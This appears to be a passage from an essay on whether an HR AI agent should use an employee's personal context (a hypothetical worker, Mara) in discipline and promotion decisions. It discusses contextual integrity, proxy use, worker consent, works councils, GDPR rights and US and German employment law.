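One reply to these objections is to let personal context reduce a penalty but never increase it. The agent would first reach a recommendation from the attendance record, the rules and Mara's own explanation, if she gave one. It would then reconsider the case with the personal context included, and the employer would adopt the milder of the two recommendations. Suppose the first recommendation was a warning. Mara would get no warning if her hospital visits led the agent to recommend no action, but she would still get only the warning if her calendar led it to recommend dismissal.

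This removes much of the reason to search for faults, because anything damaging the agent found would not affect the result. It also guarantees that Mara would do no worse in this decision than under a task-limited agent. The employer would have a record of both results, so it could see how often personal context mattered and for whom.

The rule is harder to apply when the context contradicts what an employee has said. Suppose Mara says the hospital visits made her late, and her manager is ready to believe her, but the calendar shows that every visit was in the afternoon. Applied strictly, the rule would require the employer to ignore the calendar and accept her excuse, which many employers would find absurd. But if they may use the calendar to disprove her explanation, context can count against her, and any excuse gives them a reason to search. An employer could limit this harm by checking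 only the dates she mentions, and telling her first.

Some facts, like the burnout chats, may also both excuse Mara's past lateness and predict more of it. To follow the rule, the agent would have to use the excuse and disregard the prediction, even though both may come from the same sentence. Experiments can test whether models can do this reliably, but instructing them to do it doesn't prove that they have.

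Promotions are a bigger problem, because a fact that helps one candidate harms another. If the agent discounts Mara's late starts because of the hospital visits and she takes the last place on the shortlist, a colleague loses that place because of information they can't see or challenge. Both are employees, so it isn't clear what using context only in the employee's favour would mean. The same problem arises with layoffs and with raises from a fixed budget. The rule therefore suits decisions about one person measured against a standard, such as a warning for lateness. For the shortlist, the employer could give every candidate the same chance to explain a poor attendance record.

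Even a rule that works for the warning would not protect Mara if the same agent, or the manager who read its report, helped to choose the team lead a week later. The employer could have a separate agent examine the personal context and pass on only a conclusion, such as "four of the six late starts excused", so that her manager would not learn the reason from the agent. But Mara would have to trust an algorithm to understand her situation, which participants in Newman and colleagues' experiments were reluctant to do.

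## The case for following the norms under which information was shared

People usually share personal facts for a reason. Suppose Mara told her manager about her son's hospital visits so she could start later on those days, and the manager entered the dates in the shift-planning system. She told the company assistant about her burnout to get help with her workload. Supporters of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, would want the HR agent to respect the terms on which Mara shared each fact unless there was a good justification for departing from them.

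Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the theory to explain why surveillance in public can violate privacy, which older theories struggled to do. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that different areas of life have their own standards of fairness. In her theory, each setting likewise has its own norms for personal information. Some norms cover what people may reveal. For example, patients tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Other norms cover whether the person who learns a fact may pass it on.

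Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, sets out the theory in full. In extracts collected by Internet2, a technology consortium of US universities, she describes each flow of information by five parameters:

- The data subject is the person the information is about.
- The sender is the person or organisation that passes it on.
- The recipient is the person or organisation that gets it.
- The information type is the kind of fact, such as a diagnosis or a salary.
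- The transmission principle is the condition on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent or because the law requires it.

The theory identifies people by role. A family doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending it to the patient's employer would break the norm. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that a description has to include all five parameters, because people will fill in a missing one differently.

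### Finding a norm and justifying a breach

A norm may come from law, a professional code or custom, and often nobody has written it down. Nissenbaum gives the workplace example that people don't ask their coworkers, even friends, what they earn. To find a norm, an analyst identifies the setting and people's roles in it, then looks at what people in those roles ordinarily tell each other and on what terms. Surprise or anger is often a sign that someone has broken a norm.

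If a new practice changes one of the parameters in a way the norm does not allow, there is a presumption against it. Nissenbaum lets this presumption be overridden, because the theory would otherwise rule out many beneficial changes. She compares the new practice with the old one by looking at whose interests each helps or harms, how each affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether each serves the purposes of the setting.

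Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials even if the patient objects. Nissenbaum defends this departure from strict confidentiality because it serves health, which is the purpose of medicine. Letting employers see medical records would work against that purpose, because patients who feared it might lie to their doctors or stay away, endangering themselves and others. An employer's interest in hiring healthy people would not outweigh that harm.

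### Mara's information as four flows

| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara asks for later shifts | Mara and her son | Mara | Her manager, who plans the shifts | Dates of hospital visits | Voluntarily, so that her shifts can move |
| Mara asks for help with her workload | Mara | Mara | The company assistant | Burnout | Voluntarily, to get help |
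| The HR agent reads the shift note | Mara and her son | Her manager, through the shift system | The HR agent, which advises on discipline and promotion | Dates of hospital visits | Under HR's permissions, without telling Mara |
| The HR agent reads the chats | Mara | The company assistant | The HR agent, which advises on discipline and promotion | Burnout | Under HR's permissions, without telling Mara |

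Mara's request for later shifts follows a familiar norm. Employees tell managers about family difficulties so that the two can arrange work around them. But the information she shares is also about her son. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds "secondary subjects" to the five parameters for cases like this, and lists calendar entries among the records that often concern several people. A parent can reasonably speak for a child when asking for a later start, but it is harder to argue that she also speaks for him in whatever HR does with the dates afterwards.

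When the HR agent reads the shift note, the recipient and the terms both change, so there is a presumption against using the note. Using it to decide on the warning is probably still justified, because Mara benefits if the dates excuse her, the decision is fairer, and employees have more reason to tell their managers about such problems. If the agent uses the note for the shortlist, Mara loses a chance because of something she said in order to keep doing her job well. If colleagues then kept quiet about their own hospital visits, managers would have more unexplained absences to cover.

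The burnout chats are harder to assess because company assistants are new and their norms are unsettled. If staff use the assistant like a confidential helpline, HR should not read the chats. If they use it like company email, they may half expect someone to read what they write. Even then, using the chats for the shortlist would deter people from speaking up, just as using the shift note would.

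A test of task relevance gives different answers from contextual integrity in some of these cases. Suppose team leads have to open the office at eight. Morning hospital visits are then relevant to the job, and an agent limited to relevant facts could use them. Under contextual integrity, the agent should not use the shift note and should let the employer ask every candidate about early starts. A relevance test can also be stricter. If Mara is happy for her manager to tell the teammates covering her shift where she is, that flow is appropriate under contextual integrity, although the teammates need to know only that she is away. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means sharing as little as possible.

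The GDPR's compatibility test also depends partly on the context in which an employer collected data, so it will often give the same result as contextual integrity. But the GDPR test starts from the purpose the employer specified, while contextual integrity starts from what people in that setting expect.

A fixed list of sensitive data would do worse in Mara's case. If it included health information, it could keep the hospital dates out of the shift system, where Mara wants them. It would probably miss her remark to a teammate that she might move to another city next year, even though that remark could easily keep her from getting the promotion. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, argue against relying on data type alone, partly because AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones.

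They also think people exaggerate this power of inference. They use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex idea to fit data that barely represents it. An agent would be doing this if it scored leadership potential from messages about exhaustion. The employer may therefore learn very little from a fact that looks relevant to the shortlist.

Mara's post about union organising shows that it matters who receives information, as well as whether it is public. Nissenbaum points out that being noticed at a political rally by a fellow protester is different from being recorded there by a police camera. Mara's colleagues may read her post as fellow workers, but an HR agent that collects it while preparing a shortlist is a very different recipient.

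### When an agent uses a fact without passing it on

Contextual integrity is about information moving from one party to another, but an agent can use a fact without telling anyone. Suppose a single agent plans Mara's shifts and drafts the shortlist. It learned about the hospital visits properly, while moving her shifts. If it then ranks her lower because of the visits, no other person or system has learned about them, and it isn't obvious that any information has flowed.

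Some researchers count moving information from one role to another as a flow. The norms identify senders and recipients by role, so an agent planning shifts and the same agent advising on promotions are two different recipients. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a document-retrieval system built on this principle. It refuses a doctor who asks for a medical record while acting as an administrator. In a test on a fictional clinic, 1,620 of the 2,520 requester-document pairs crossed a boundary of this kind, and the system refused them all.

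Separating information by role works better for software than for people. A manager who has heard about the hospital cannot forget it when choosing a team lead, but an employer can give the promotion agent its own memory and permissions. Separation does not help when two uses fall within the same role. An agent that opens Mara's medical certificate to excuse two late starts may also take it as a sign that she will be ill again, and the sender, recipient and terms are the same for both uses.

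Inference is harder to control. Nissenbaum argues that the norms for a fact still apply to anyone who infers it. If Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook may not deduce it from the user's friends. By the same reasoning, an agent that infers Mara's hospital appointments from her lateness on Tuesdays needs as much justification as one that opened her calendar. But the agent needs the attendance record for its work, so the employer cannot prevent the inference by restricting what the agent receives.

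*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) argues that the use of personal information needs its own rule. Its main example is Target, the US retailer that predicted from customers' shopping which of them were pregnant and marketed baby products to them. Because nobody can reliably prevent such inferences, the paper would require a system to "simulate ignorance" of a protected fact by keeping both the fact and its proxies out of its decisions.

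They define a forbidden proxy with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, ε, measures how strongly an intermediate result in the program is associated with the protected fact. The second, δ, measures how much that result influences the output. The program makes proxy use of the fact if some intermediate result reaches the chosen thresholds for both. Suppose the agent calculates that Mara is often late on Tuesdays, which strongly suggests a regular hospital appointment. This counts as proxy use if it lowers her ranking enough, but not if it has no effect on the ranking.

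Datta and colleagues leave it to a person to decide whether a proxy use is wrong. An employer could therefore permit use of the Tuesdays to excuse Mara in the warning but forbid it in the shortlist. Looking inside the program can also expose disguised proxy use. For example, an employer might reject parents with hospital appointments, along with enough other people to hide the pattern. Someone who looked only at the results could miss this, but the intermediate calculation would still be in the program.

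The method is hard to apply to Mara's agent, though. Datta and colleagues tested it on decision trees, linear models and random forests, whose calculations an auditor can read step by step, and they assumed that the operator was not trying to evade detection. An auditor can't read a large language model's calculations this way, so a more practical check is to run the case with and without the fact, although this covers only the facts someone thinks to test.

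Anupam Datta, who had worked with Nissenbaum on the theory, urged her to add the use of information as another parameter, and in 2019 she wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded". She was thinking of company takeovers, in which a buyer acquires data that the two firms could not otherwise have exchanged. An employer that replaces its separate wellbeing and HR tools with one agent would create much the same problem.

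The two answers are closer in practice than they look. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that US health privacy rules already limit what recipients may do with information. Mara's manager could likewise receive the hospital dates on the condition that they are used only to plan shifts, but someone would still have to check whether the agent kept to that condition. An employer would do best to separate the roles where it can, then test whether facts the agent already has affect its decisions.

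### Surveys of what people consider appropriate

Survey evidence gives some support to a rule about how information is used. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) describes a 2016 survey in which Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum showed 569 people short scenarios about personal information. Whether a scenario met people's expectations depended more on how someone used the information than on its type or sensitivity. This also counts against fixed lists of sensitive data.

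Martin and Nissenbaum's scenarios included less detail than the theory requires. They gave only the type of information, who collected it and for what purpose, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) note in *Position*. Martin and Nissenbaum left out the rest to keep the scenarios readable.

Other surveys deal with the workplace directly. *Good Intentions, Bad Inventions* (2022) asked people to rate workplace technologies, including software that reads and analyses work emails, on seven-point scales for difficulty of adoption, intrusiveness and harm. Asking about intrusion and harm separately is sensible, because Mara might find such software intrusive without expecting it to hurt her. But ratings of a whole technology can't settle her case, because she might welcome an analysis of her emails that only she could see and object if the same analysis went to her manager.

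The device may matter too. *My Privacy for their Security* (2022) used a survey and interviews to compare what employees expect of their employers' security software on company devices and on their own. Mara may reasonably expect more privacy for a message about burnout if she typed it on her own phone.

An employer could measure its staff's expectations by adapting the design of *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). In that study, 300 participants each judged how appropriate and how worrying the use of their own ChatGPT history would be in 30 scenarios. The scenarios varied factors including who used the history, for what purpose, what it contained and whether the person had consented. For Mara's company, the recipients could be a manager and an HR agent, and the purposes could be the warning and the shortlist.

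The answers would still be only a starting point. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn against treating preferences as norms, since patients may dislike disease reporting even though it benefits public health. At work the opposite mistake seems more likely, since staff may call a practice acceptable because they have never been able to refuse it.

### Who gets to say what the norm is

Two people acting in good faith can apply contextual integrity to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, law professor Diamantis argues that courts would constantly have this problem. Nissenbaum has compared searching on Google to doing research in a public library, which would make a person's searches confidential. Google would probably describe the people searching as consumers of its services. Diamantis adds that the library comparison could also help Google, which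 could claim the right to ask for identification because libraries do so before lending books.

Mara's employer could make a similar argument. If she compares the assistant to a company doctor, the employer can reply that company doctors often report on whether someone is fit to work. The final evaluation may not settle the matter either, because the theory does not rank the values people have to weigh, such as fairness and efficiency.

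This objection is serious, but it also applies to the alternatives, since people can dispute how broadly to define a task and what belongs on a list of sensitive data. Writing out the five parameters at least shows where Mara and her employer disagree. In the case of the chats, they disagree about the terms on which she wrote them. Diamantis accepts that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available and suggests that its supporters could commit to one party's perspective. In employment, the natural choice would be the employee's perspective, because the employer can remove most doubts by telling staff in advance who will read what.

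But the employer's announcements also shape what staff expect. Suppose the company first uses chats with the assistant to report average stress by department. Later it reports by team, then flags individuals so that someone can offer them support, and eventually managers check the flags before appraisals. Each change is small, and by the end employees may expect all of it. Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's admission that her framework seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice".

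Diamantis also expects courts' mistakes to accumulate in companies' favour. If a court wrongly forbids a practice, the company can try again with a slightly different version. If a court wrongly allows one, people get used to it, and it becomes part of the norm for the next case. This is a prediction about courts and consumers rather than a finding about workplaces, but it seems at least as plausible for employees, who can't easily change employers to avoid a new tool.

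Nissenbaum answers that a long-standing norm can also fail the evaluation. She concedes that critics may find her trust in established norms naive, and hopes that a careful evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention". Whether it does depends heavily on who carries out the evaluation. An employer could protect employees more firmly by judging each fact by the terms that applied when the employee shared it. Mara's messages from the spring would then stay out of the shortlist even if the company changed its policy in the autumn, but messages she sent after the change would not be protected.

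### Loose versions of the theory in AI research

An employer may also buy a product that applies contextual integrity in name only. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine studies of language models that used the theory. Seven specified all five of its parameters, but only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information. The others looked for leaks of sensitive or irrelevant data, or for breaches of rules. All nine used stand-ins for norms, such as laws or raters' opinions, and none assessed whether the norms were legitimate.

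These shortcuts can change the verdict. One of the nine designs defines private information as whatever is irrelevant to the task, which is the same as the task-limited position. Laws are also an imperfect guide, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. A later paper, *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026), still takes a similar shortcut. It studied agents on a simulated social network and counted a violation when a sensitive attribute appeared outside a context that warranted it. The attributes came from ten areas such as health and finance, so the measure still depends partly on a fixed list.

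Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that research using only parts of the framework can be useful, for example to check compliance with a law, if researchers say that this is what they are measuring. A filter that keeps medical details out of a promotion file would help Mara whatever its maker called it. But her employer may wrongly take the filter as proof that every use of her information is appropriate.

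They suggest that experts, officials and industry may need to deliberate about norms. Nobody can do that each time an agent opens a file, so people have to settle the norms beforehand. Thornton and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their tests, in which models were much better at recognising how sensitive a document was than at working out who should receive it. They want an accountable authority to write the policy and ordinary software to enforce it, but acknowledge that their system would enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one. In Mara's company, the HR department is the obvious choice to write that policy, but it also runs the agent that drafts the shortlist.

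## The case for letting workers decide

Supporters of worker control would give employees, not just the HR department, a say in the rules on personal information. Mara, for example, has the most to lose from a bad decision, and she knows things that aren't in the records, such as whether her son's hospital visits are about to end.

Control includes the power to have the agent consider personal facts as well as to keep them out. Mara may want the agent to take the visits into account in the warning, and would be dismayed to learn that it never had. This control could take three forms. She could give or refuse consent to each use of a fact. Her representatives could agree rules with the employer for all staff. Or she could have the right to see what the agent used, correct it and contest the result.

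### Whether workers can refuse

In principle, individual consent would let Mara release the hospital dates for the warning, withhold them from the shortlist and keep her burnout chats out of both. But data protection authorities doubt that employees can refuse freely, and research on workplace technology helps explain why.

For *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues held six focus groups with 15 people from ten organisations, including managers, software developers and a union organiser. They asked participants to imagine Amellio, an optional app that managers encourage employees to use. It collects data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and reports to employees on their own wellbeing. The groups discussed whether agreement to such an app could be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific,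 a standard the researchers borrowed from sexual consent.

Several participants thought employees might agree because they did not want to disappoint a manager or damage the relationship. Even asking questions seemed risky. The researchers had described a meeting where employees could raise worries with their manager and one of the app's developers, and one participant compared it to "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another worried that the app would reveal their autism, but would not tell a manager about that worry. Mara would face the same difficulty if she asked HR to keep the agent out of her chats.

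A redesigned consent screen helped only partly. Participants liked that it let them choose which data to share, though one still felt that it was designed as if the answer would be yes. They also wanted to be able to change their minds later, but that helps less once a manager already knows the information.

The group was small and recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and the app was imaginary. The study shows how pressure to agree could work, but not how common it is. One participant saw coercion only in an app aimed at an individual, not in one offered to all staff.

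Where employers have more power, refusal can be dangerous. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) examines how domestic workers in the UK experience AI-driven devices in the homes where they work. One participant had seen an employer slap a colleague after a camera showed her using her phone. The participant said fear made it impossible to refuse when the employer demanded to check the phone. Conditions in Mara's office are far less severe, but a single parent who can't afford to lose her job may also feel she has no real choice.

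Consent would mean more if the employer never asked for it. The agent would leave personal facts alone by default, and every notice of a possible warning would invite the employee to add an explanation and choose how it may be used. Mara would then have no request to refuse. But this is close to asking her and, like asking, it fails people who are too exhausted or mistrustful to reply.

### Agreements that cover all staff

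Workers who can't safely refuse on their own may be able to do so as a group. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which represents them within the company. On some subjects, the employer can act only with the council's agreement, a right called co-determination. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration board decides, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*.

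One of those subjects is technology that monitors staff. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act covers devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the law firm Luther's translation. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains that the courts apply this to any device suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An agent that can read Mara's calendar and attendance record would almost certainly qualify. The EU's AI Act gives works councils a weaker right. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) notes that Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform the council before using a high-risk system, but not to get its agreement.

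Co-determination doesn't extend to data protection in general, so an employer need not negotiate every detail of how it handles personal data, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court decided that a works council had no co-determination right where an employer let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools through private accounts, as Employment Law Worldview reported. A manager who pastes Mara's record into a private chatbot could therefore escape a rule that binds the official HR agent. Employers have complaints too, and Luther argues that some councils obstruct new software merely to exercise their rights.

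A collective agreement can set limits on how an employer uses workers' data, as a dispute about HR software shows. In 2017 a German company began moving employee data from its SAP system to Workday, a cloud service that its corporate group was introducing everywhere. The company and its works council agreed that during the test phase it could transfer only ten listed items, such as names, start dates and work contact details, and could not use Workday to appraise anyone. The chairman of the works council later sued, complaining that the company had also sent his pay details, tax number, nationality, marital status and other data to its parent company's server in the United States.

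Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much freedom such agreements have, and the court answered in December 2024 in *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23). Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to set more specific rules on employee data, by law or through collective agreements. The court held that those rules must still satisfy the rest of the regulation, including the requirement that processing be necessary. It accepted that employers and works councils usually know best what a workplace needs. But it said they may not give up employees' protection for economic or practical reasons, and that national courts must be able to review their agreement in full.

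An agreement can therefore tighten the limits on an agent but can't loosen them. If Mara's works council agreed that the agent could read everyone's chats with the company assistant, perhaps in exchange for better pay, a court would still ask whether the agent needed to read them.

When the case returned to Germany in May 2025, the Federal Labour Court ruled for the chairman. The court's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2026), explains that once an agreement gives a complete list of the data needed for a test, a court will not normally accept that the employer needed more. If Mara's works council agreed a complete list of sources for promotion decisions and her calendar wasn't on it, her employer would presumably struggle to justify opening it.

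The chairman himself gained little from enforcing the limit. He had asked for 3,000 euros, according to heise online's *Too much data in the cloud*, and the court awarded him 200 for losing control of his data. Under the judgment, Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21*, he also had to pay all the costs of the first trial and fourteen fifteenths of the costs of the appeals. Few employees would sue on those terms, so the list depends heavily on a works council willing to check it.

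Majorities can also neglect minorities. A works council might accept a strict lateness rule because most of its members have no children in hospital, and Mara would have to follow it. Collective control works best when each worker also has the right to add an explanation.

### What workers ask of AI managers

Some researchers have asked workers what control they would want over an AI system that acts as a manager. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied "manager clones", agents trained on a particular manager's messages and decisions to act in that manager's place. In six two-hour workshops, 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and then discussed short stories about working with such agents.

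Participants sometimes saw value in an agent knowing about their personal circumstances. One worker was tired of explaining her visa situation to a manager who then had to explain it to his own manager and to HR. Participants suggested an agent could remember such details and pass them on accurately. Mara might also be glad not to explain the hospital visits every time her shifts change.

Participants were much more cautious about decisions. One worker wanted a human to review any decision on hiring, promotion or dismissal. Others wanted to know what data the system collected and why it had reached a decision. One suggested that a union or another third party could organise appeals. They also proposed a protected right to ask for a human instead of the agent.

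Both managers and workers expected open refusal to fail. They imagined that employers would replace anyone who refused with someone more compliant, except perhaps where skilled staff were scarce. Hu and colleagues recommend that workers be able to exclude the agent from settings such as evaluation and promotion without asking a manager each time. They also want employers to ensure that resisting the agent doesn't quietly count against anyone.

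The stories were fictional, and most participants had not used the technology they described. Workers also spoke in front of managers, which may have made them more guarded, although the researchers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge what managers said.

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about systems they already used. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the study calls management, a group that included two crew members at a chain where a system assigned their shifts and stations. Workers' needs depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it. Doctors, who made the final decision, wanted help checking the AI's suggestions. Bank staff, who had to explain a system's loan refusals, wanted reasons they could give to customers.

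Two of the bankers described a problem much like Mara's. Some customers had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster, and the system gave the bankers little opportunity to record this or change the result. The two bankers wanted the decision to take more context into account, and they wanted the power to add it themselves.

People in the management group had to explain why they departed from the system's recommendations, but not why they followed them. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with the AI had to justify this to the team. A manager who wanted to excuse Mara against the agent's advice might face the same pressure, so a right to human review helps only if the reviewer can disagree without penalty.

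The crew members complained about patterns. One wondered why the system kept putting the same colleague on the same station and whether speed was really the reason. An explanation of a single shift could not answer that. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend giving workers a collective way to challenge how a system behaves over time. Mara could contest her own warning and never discover that the agent warns parents of sick children more often than other staff, but a works council with access to all the warnings might notice.

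Sixteen interviews can't show how common these wishes are, and many of the systems were simpler than Mara's agent. Still, workers in both studies wanted more say over decisions, but they didn't always want the system to know less.

### Rights to see, correct and contest

The law already gives workers some control after the agent has acted. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Mara can ask her employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. The employer must also tell her what the data is used for, who has received it, how long it will be kept and where any data she didn't provide came from. The response should show that the HR agent had stored her burnout chats, but it may not show whether they changed the decision, because Article 15 guarantees an explanation of the logic only for certain automated decisions.

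Article 16 lets her correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, for instance by adding a statement. She could use it to add the hospital dates to her attendance record. It would not help her much with the chats, because they are accurate. She objects to their being counted at all, so she would have to challenge their use.

Article 22 protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions the person has explicitly consented to and decisions necessary for a contract. In both cases, Mara could still give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Losing a promotion would probably be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but it is less certain that a first warning would be.

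The word "solely" is the main weakness, since an employer can avoid the rule by having a manager approve whatever the agent recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An agent's ranking of candidates could also count as an automated decision if managers nearly always follow it.

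Rights of access also do little for workers if employers can ignore them without penalty. In June 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court paused two cases about damages for employers' failure to answer access requests, pending a ruling by the EU's highest court on a related question (Bundesarbeitsgericht, *Mitteilung zu den Verfahren 8 AZR 308/24 und 8 AZR 4/25*, 2025).

California has adopted similar rights under its consumer privacy law, which also covers employees of larger businesses. The regulations, approved in September 2025, give businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. Those decisions include hiring, pay, promotion, suspension and dismissal, so the shortlist would probably count but the warning might not. Employees will be entitled to notice before the business uses the technology on them and, on request, an explanation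 of how it reached a decision about them. They will also be able to opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the employer offers an appeal to a human with the authority to change the result.

The California rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a manager understands the agent's recommendation, considers other relevant information and can overrule it. Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, was also written to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is broader, covering technology that materially influences a decision, and it lets people correct wrong data and ask for human review after an unfavourable result.

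### The Eightfold lawsuit

Some US workers are trying to get similar rights from a much older law. In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in California. Eightfold sells software that helps employers rank candidates. The applicants allege that it gathered information about them that they had not supplied and scored their fit for a job from zero to five, without letting them see or dispute the result. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and said it uses data that candidates or its customers provide.

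Their theory rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which also covers background reports for employment. Under the Act, a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others is a consumer reporting agency. The applicants argue that Eightfold does this and that its scores are reports. If they are right, an employer would have to tell applicants that it was getting a report, get their written permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could dispute errors, and Eightfold would have to investigate.

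The argument depends largely on whether Eightfold supplies its own reports or only software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants. Under this theory, no one would have to show that the scores were biased, which is hard to do from outside. But it probably wouldn't help Mara, because her employer's agent reads the company's own files and no outside company is supplying a report about her. It might help her if the employer bought a risk score that a supplier had compiled from other sources.

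### When other people's openness makes silence suspicious

When disclosure is voluntary, workers who explain themselves make those who stay silent look worse, and better consent forms can't solve this. Suppose ten analysts were each late six times, and their manager believes that five of them have a good reason. If nobody explains, each has an even chance of having a good reason. If four of the five explain, only one of the six who remain silent has a good reason, so the chance for each falls to one in six. If Mara is that one, she looks worse even though she has done nothing. She will feel pressure to explain, and if she does, the other five will look worse still.

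Workers differ in what they want others to know about them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked workers whether feedback about them should include how much they had relied on AI. About 30% wanted it left out, and the researchers removed it. If they had removed it only for the workers who asked, anyone reading the feedback might have guessed why it was missing.

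The best reply distinguishes two ways silence can hurt a worker. If Mara gives no explanation, she may get the warning that six late starts would normally bring, because of the lateness. Her silence would hurt her in the second way if the agent treated it as a sign of carelessness and recommended something harsher, or ranked her lower for the shortlist. An employer can forbid this, and can make the rule easier to keep by hiding from both the agent and the manager which workers were asked for an explanation and declined.

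Her employer could also let her reveal less when she explains, by having an occupational health adviser check the hospital letters and pass on only the conclusion. A separate agent could do much the same. This helps people with good reasons they would rather keep private, but it doesn't remove the pressure on the others, since an unexcused late start still looks worse once most are excused.

For the shortlist, a collective rule is safer than individual choice. If candidates may volunteer that they have no caring duties, some will, and when Mara says nothing about her son, the employer will infer that she has such duties. An agreement that keeps family circumstances out of promotion decisions would therefore have to bind even the candidates who want to mention theirs. A colleague with no children might resent losing an advantage, but without that restriction Mara's right to stay silent would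 give her very little protection.

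## Facts that employment law excludes and facts it requires

Employment law settles part of the dispute over Mara, though the rules differ by country. In the United States, her son's illness can count as genetic information about her, and her employer must not hold it against her. A German employer that cuts jobs has to count him as a dependant, which helps her keep her job. An agent that never learned about Mara's family could follow the American rule but not the German one.

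### Facts an employer may not use

Most US employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them or refuse to promote them for any reason that no law forbids. No general rule stops employers from considering employees' private lives. If Mara told a teammate that she might move to another city next year, her manager could hold that against her. The laws that do protect employees each cover a particular kind of fact.

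The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits employers' questions as well as their decisions. Once someone has started work, an employer may make medical inquiries only if they are "job-related and consistent with business necessity", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical examinations and inquiries specifically permitted* (2024). Searching files can count as a medical inquiry. In an informal letter, staff lawyers at the EEOC (2011), the federal agency that enforces the Act, saw no basis for treating access to stored health records differently from searching an employee's belongings for signs of a disability. The letter concerns electronic medical records and isn't an official opinion. But if its reasoning is right, an agent that opens Mara's medical certificate while preparing a shortlist has made a medical inquiry, and the employer would have to justify it.

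Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), genetic information includes a disease or disorder in a family member, and an adopted child counts as family (Code of Federal Regulations, *Definitions specific to GINA*). A calendar entry showing that Mara's son has diabetes would therefore be genetic information about Mara. An entry that read only "hospital, 9:00" might not be, because it names no disease.

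GINA forbids employers from requesting genetic information, including family medical history, with some exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisition of genetic information* (2014) allows a manager to ask "How's your son feeling today?" but not to follow up with probing questions, such as whether other relatives have the condition. A manager who receives an unsolicited email about a relative's health does not violate the law.

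These rules apply less clearly to an agent's searches. An Internet search counts as a request for genetic information if it is likely to turn some up, while a search of someone's belongings counts only if the employer is looking for such information. The regulation doesn't mention searches of a work mailbox or calendar, so a court would have to decide which kind of search they resemble. Even if the agent found the information innocently, the employer could not use it to discriminate against Mara.

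The National Labor Relations Act forbids most private employers from punishing union activity, including by refusing a promotion. A claimant normally has to show that the employer knew about the activity. A manager who never saw Mara's post about organising has a good defence, but it looks much weaker if the manager's agent collected the post while preparing the shortlist. The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, issued a memo on algorithmic management in 2022. A successor withdrew it in February 2025, but the Act still applies.

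A few states protect lawful conduct outside work more generally, and this protection also depends on the type of decision. Colorado's statute forbids employers from dismissing people for lawful activities away from work, with exceptions such as conflicts of interest, but it does not mention promotion. New York's covers hiring, pay and promotion as well as dismissal, but only for listed activities, such as political campaigning and hobbies.

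EU law has stricter bans for people who get work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps. Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bars a platform's automated systems from processing any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, including conversations with other workers and their representatives. It also bars platforms from collecting data while someone is not working or offering to work, from predicting whether someone will exercise a right such as joining a union, and from inferring health, beliefs or union membership. EU members must write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026.

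If Mara delivered meals through an app, the platform's automated systems could not use her remarks about burnout for any decision, even to excuse her. She is an office employee, so this ban neither protects her nor stops an automated system from using the remarks to help her.

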